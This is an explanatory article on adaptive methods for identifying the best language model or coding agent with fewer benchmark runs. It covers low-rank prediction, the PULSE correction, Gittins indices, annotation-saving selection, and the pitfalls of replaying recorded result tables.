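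Fifty correct picks out of 50 are also consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%. More repeats would narrow that range for these six tables but would provide little evidence of how well the method works on other tables.

### Using similarity between models' answers

Adaptive methods can also save runs because models tend to pass and fail the same questions. The simplest way to use this is to give all the remaining models the same questions, as Synchronized Successive Rejects does. Lyu and colleagues report that it had the lowest average error rate of the methods they compared on 15 benchmarks, and that it can cut the number of runs needed to find the best model by a factor of three. It has no settings to tune, which helps when there is no complete set of earlier results to practise on.

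The second method from Zhou and colleagues, UCB-E-LRF, predicts the hidden cells using *low-rank factorization*, which represents each model and each question by a few numbers and combines them to predict a score. UCB-E-LRF uses one number for each and multiplies them, so a model with 0.9 and a question with 0.8 give a predicted score of 0.72. The program fits 64 versions of these predictions, each with some of the data left out, and runs the chosen model on the question where the versions disagree most.

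Compared with UCB-E, this method saved about another 10% of the full table on the hard prompt-selection problems but needed 2% to 3% more on easy tables. On the GSM8K prompts, much of the benefit disappeared when the method used predictions to estimate scores but chose questions at random.

### When the predictions are wrong

Suppose a model has passed 70 of its first 100 questions on a 1,000-question benchmark. The program predicts an average of 0.80 on the other 900, but the model would pass only 70% of them. Adding the predictions to the recorded results gives 790 passes, or 79%, instead of the true 70%. If the program makes this mistake for some models and not others, it can pick the wrong winner.

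Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, correct for such errors much as SOLD corrects a judge's predictions. Their method, PULSE, draws one of the 900 remaining questions at random, subtracts the prediction from the actual result, and multiplies the difference by 900. If the prediction was 0.80, a pass adds 180 to the total and a failure subtracts 720. The estimate becomes 97% after a pass or 7% after a failure, but it averages 70% because the model passes 70% of the time. PULSE averages many such estimates. It also multiplies the predictions by a weight between 0 and 1, which it lowers when the predictions have been poor.

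With the ideal weight, predictions whose correlation with the true scores is ρ reduce the variance of the correction to 1 − ρ² times its value without them. A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the variance, and uncorrelated predictions leave it unchanged. But the method has to estimate the weight from earlier results, so poor predictions can still add some noise.

Tolochinsky and colleagues replayed two tables of recorded results with about 2,200 models each, one covering 12,000 questions and the other 9,500. They repeated each test 500 times with a budget of 540,800 cells, or 2% to 3% of a table. To pick the best model 95% of the time, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer cells than UCB-E. A version that treated the predictions as real scores did worse than both methods throughout.

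That last result seems to conflict with the success of UCB-E-LRF, which also uses uncorrected predictions. One likely reason is that Tolochinsky and colleagues revealed a much smaller share of each table. A weak model may have answered only its first 64 questions out of 12,000, so predictions would make up more than 99% of an uncorrected estimate of its score.

PULSE also had an advantage over UCB-E, because it used the complete results of about 2,200 older models to learn what the questions were like. The saving holds for someone who already has such results, but on a new benchmark someone would first have to produce them. Agent benchmarks have far fewer past results. The eight that Ndzomga studied had results for 13 to 101 agents.

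### Unequal prices and when to stop

Most of these methods treat every cell as equally expensive. GittinsEval, the method in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, accounts for each model's price. A model's priority, or *Gittins index*, is the lowest guaranteed score that the evaluator would accept instead of testing that model further. She tests the model with the highest index and can stop altogether when that model has already answered every question.

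She also has to decide how much a better score is worth. In the main experiments with equal prices, each question was priced at the equivalent of 0.01 percentage points of score, so 100 more were worthwhile only if they were expected to improve the final choice by at least 1 point.

The replays used three tables like those of Zhou and colleagues and 57 more, one for each subject in the MMLU exam. Each MMLU table had 1,500 candidates, made by combining 15 models with 100 prompt templates. The budget was 10% of the cost of filling the table. GittinsEval often came close to the best score after spending 1% to 2% of that cost, and its stopping rule typically ended the test at 1% to 10%.

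These figures measure *regret*, the gap between the chosen candidate's score and the best score. With 1,500 candidates, many of them the same model with a slightly different prompt, finding one that scores almost as well as the best is much easier than finding the best.

The better-performing version of GittinsEval also started with information an evaluator wouldn't have. Its initial guess about the candidates' scores came from the average scores in the tables it was about to replay. The researchers chose the value of a question and the number of questions per batch after trials on the same benchmarks. They acknowledge that in real use the initial guess would have to come from related tasks or a separate sample.

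On the MMLU tables, this version had much lower regret than Synchronized Successive Rejects, especially at small budgets. Lyu and colleagues had found their own method best on 15 benchmarks. Both results can be right, because the studies used different tables and measures, but neither method is sure to be best for another evaluator.

### Saving reference answers instead of runs

Sometimes models are cheap to run but correct answers are expensive to obtain. For this case, *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) runs every model on every question first, then chooses which questions an expert should answer. Its method, SELECT-LLM, takes the models most likely to be best and picks the question on which their responses differ most, because an expert's answer can't separate models that give the same response.

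Durmazkeser and colleagues tested this on 23 data sets with 156 models in all. For each data set they drew 1,000 random samples of 200 to 1,000 questions. SELECT-LLM needed fewer expert answers than the best of five alternatives on every data set, and up to 81.8% fewer on one. In *Active Model Selection for Large Language Models*, Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues described an earlier method that saved up to 58.33%.

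The method saves nothing on model runs, so it wouldn't help the evaluator with her bug reports, where the runs are the main expense. It could help where human experts grade the work. Even then, the questions it chooses are unusually contentious, so a model's average on them doesn't estimate its score on the whole set.

### Near-ties in a finite table

The reported savings depend heavily on how far ahead the winner is. The next table shows roughly how many of 1,000 recorded questions two finalists must each answer for a 95% chance that their order so far matches their order on all 1,000. It assumes that their pass rates are near 75% and that their results differ on 12% of questions.

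| Winner's lead in the full table | Different random questions for each model | Same questions for both |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 29% | 11% |
| 3 points | 53% | 26% |
| 2 points | 72% | 45% |
| 1 point | 91% | 76% |

An adaptive method can still save most of the runs on the other models, but not on A and B. To have a 95% chance of matching their order on all 50 tasks, the evaluator would have to run both on about 44, so there is little to save on a short agent benchmark. She would then have predicted a two-task lead, which isn't good evidence that A is better. The required share of tasks is smaller when a benchmark has more tasks, which is partly why replays on 12,000 questions can succeed after revealing so few of the recorded results.

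### The recorded winner as the truth

In a replay, the model with the highest recorded score counts as the best, but it may have been lucky. The risk is greatest with many candidates and few questions, as on the smaller MMLU subjects. Suppose 1,500 candidates all have a true pass rate of 70%, each answers 100 questions, and the scores of any two have a correlation of 0.9. The highest score will still be about 5 points above the true rate on average. An algorithm that picks the top-scoring candidate gets full credit in the replay, although any other candidate would have been just as good.

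Researchers could check for this by splitting the questions in half. They would find the model with the highest score on the whole first half, then have the algorithm choose a model using only part of that half. Comparing the two models on the second half, which neither choice had used, would show whether the extra evaluation leads to a better choice on new questions.

### Run noise and waiting time

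Most of these tables hold one recorded answer per cell, so the replay treats each result as fixed. Suppose one agent leads another by 1 point on 500 recorded tasks, and each score has run noise of 1.5 points. A replay that reveals every cell will always pick the recorded leader. But if the evaluator had no prior knowledge of the true gap, fresh runs on the same tasks would reverse the order about 37% of the time.

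Replay also reveals each result immediately, without the wait of a live run. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, where tasks average 94 minutes of model time, 100 runs chosen one after another would take more than six days. They could all finish within the three-hour limit if run in parallel. Choosing runs in batches is faster but gives the algorithm fewer chances to adapt. Zhou and colleagues found that batches of 128 cells did significantly worse than batches of 32.

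Replays also simplify prices. GittinsEval uses a single price per question for each model, but an agent's cost depends on the outcome. GPT-6 Astra's unsolved tasks, for example, cost more than six times as much as its solved ones.

### Trials on agent tasks

There is little evidence from agent tasks. Ling and colleagues' survey lists eight representative adaptive methods, of which only IRT-Agent is for coding agents. It chooses the tasks that should reveal most about an agent's ability, but does not divide a budget among competing agents.

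The closest large study, by Ndzomga, used recorded results from eight agent benchmarks, but it tested a fixed selection of tasks rather than an adaptive budget. A new agent attempts only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. This keeps the tasks most likely to separate agents. Two earlier agents drawn at random would get different results about half the time on a task with a 50% pass rate, but only 18% of the time on one with a 90% pass rate.

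This reduced the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. To check the rankings, Ndzomga repeatedly left out some agents, selected tasks using the rest, and ranked the left-out agents on those tasks. Even when the left-out agents used a scaffold that was absent from the data used for selection, the best selection method put about 90% of pairs in the same order as the full benchmark. Predictions of the actual scores were much less reliable.

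The method failed on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, because only four of its 65 tasks had pass rates in the middle range. It may also work less well for the strongest agents, which can all pass a task that half of the earlier agents failed. Ndzomga recommends returning to the full benchmark after agents' abilities improve substantially. Most of the recorded results come from a single run per task, so the shorter test and the full ranking share the same lucky and unlucky runs. If the shorter test used new runs, it would probably match the full ranking less closely.

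The evaluator could try a cautious adaptive plan with only two rounds, running all ten agents on 25 tasks and then the best five on the other 25. This would take 375 runs instead of 500 and save about $400 at the median price. Before relying on the plan, she could replay it on the public task-by-task results for SWE-bench Verified to see how far the chosen agent usually falls short of the best.
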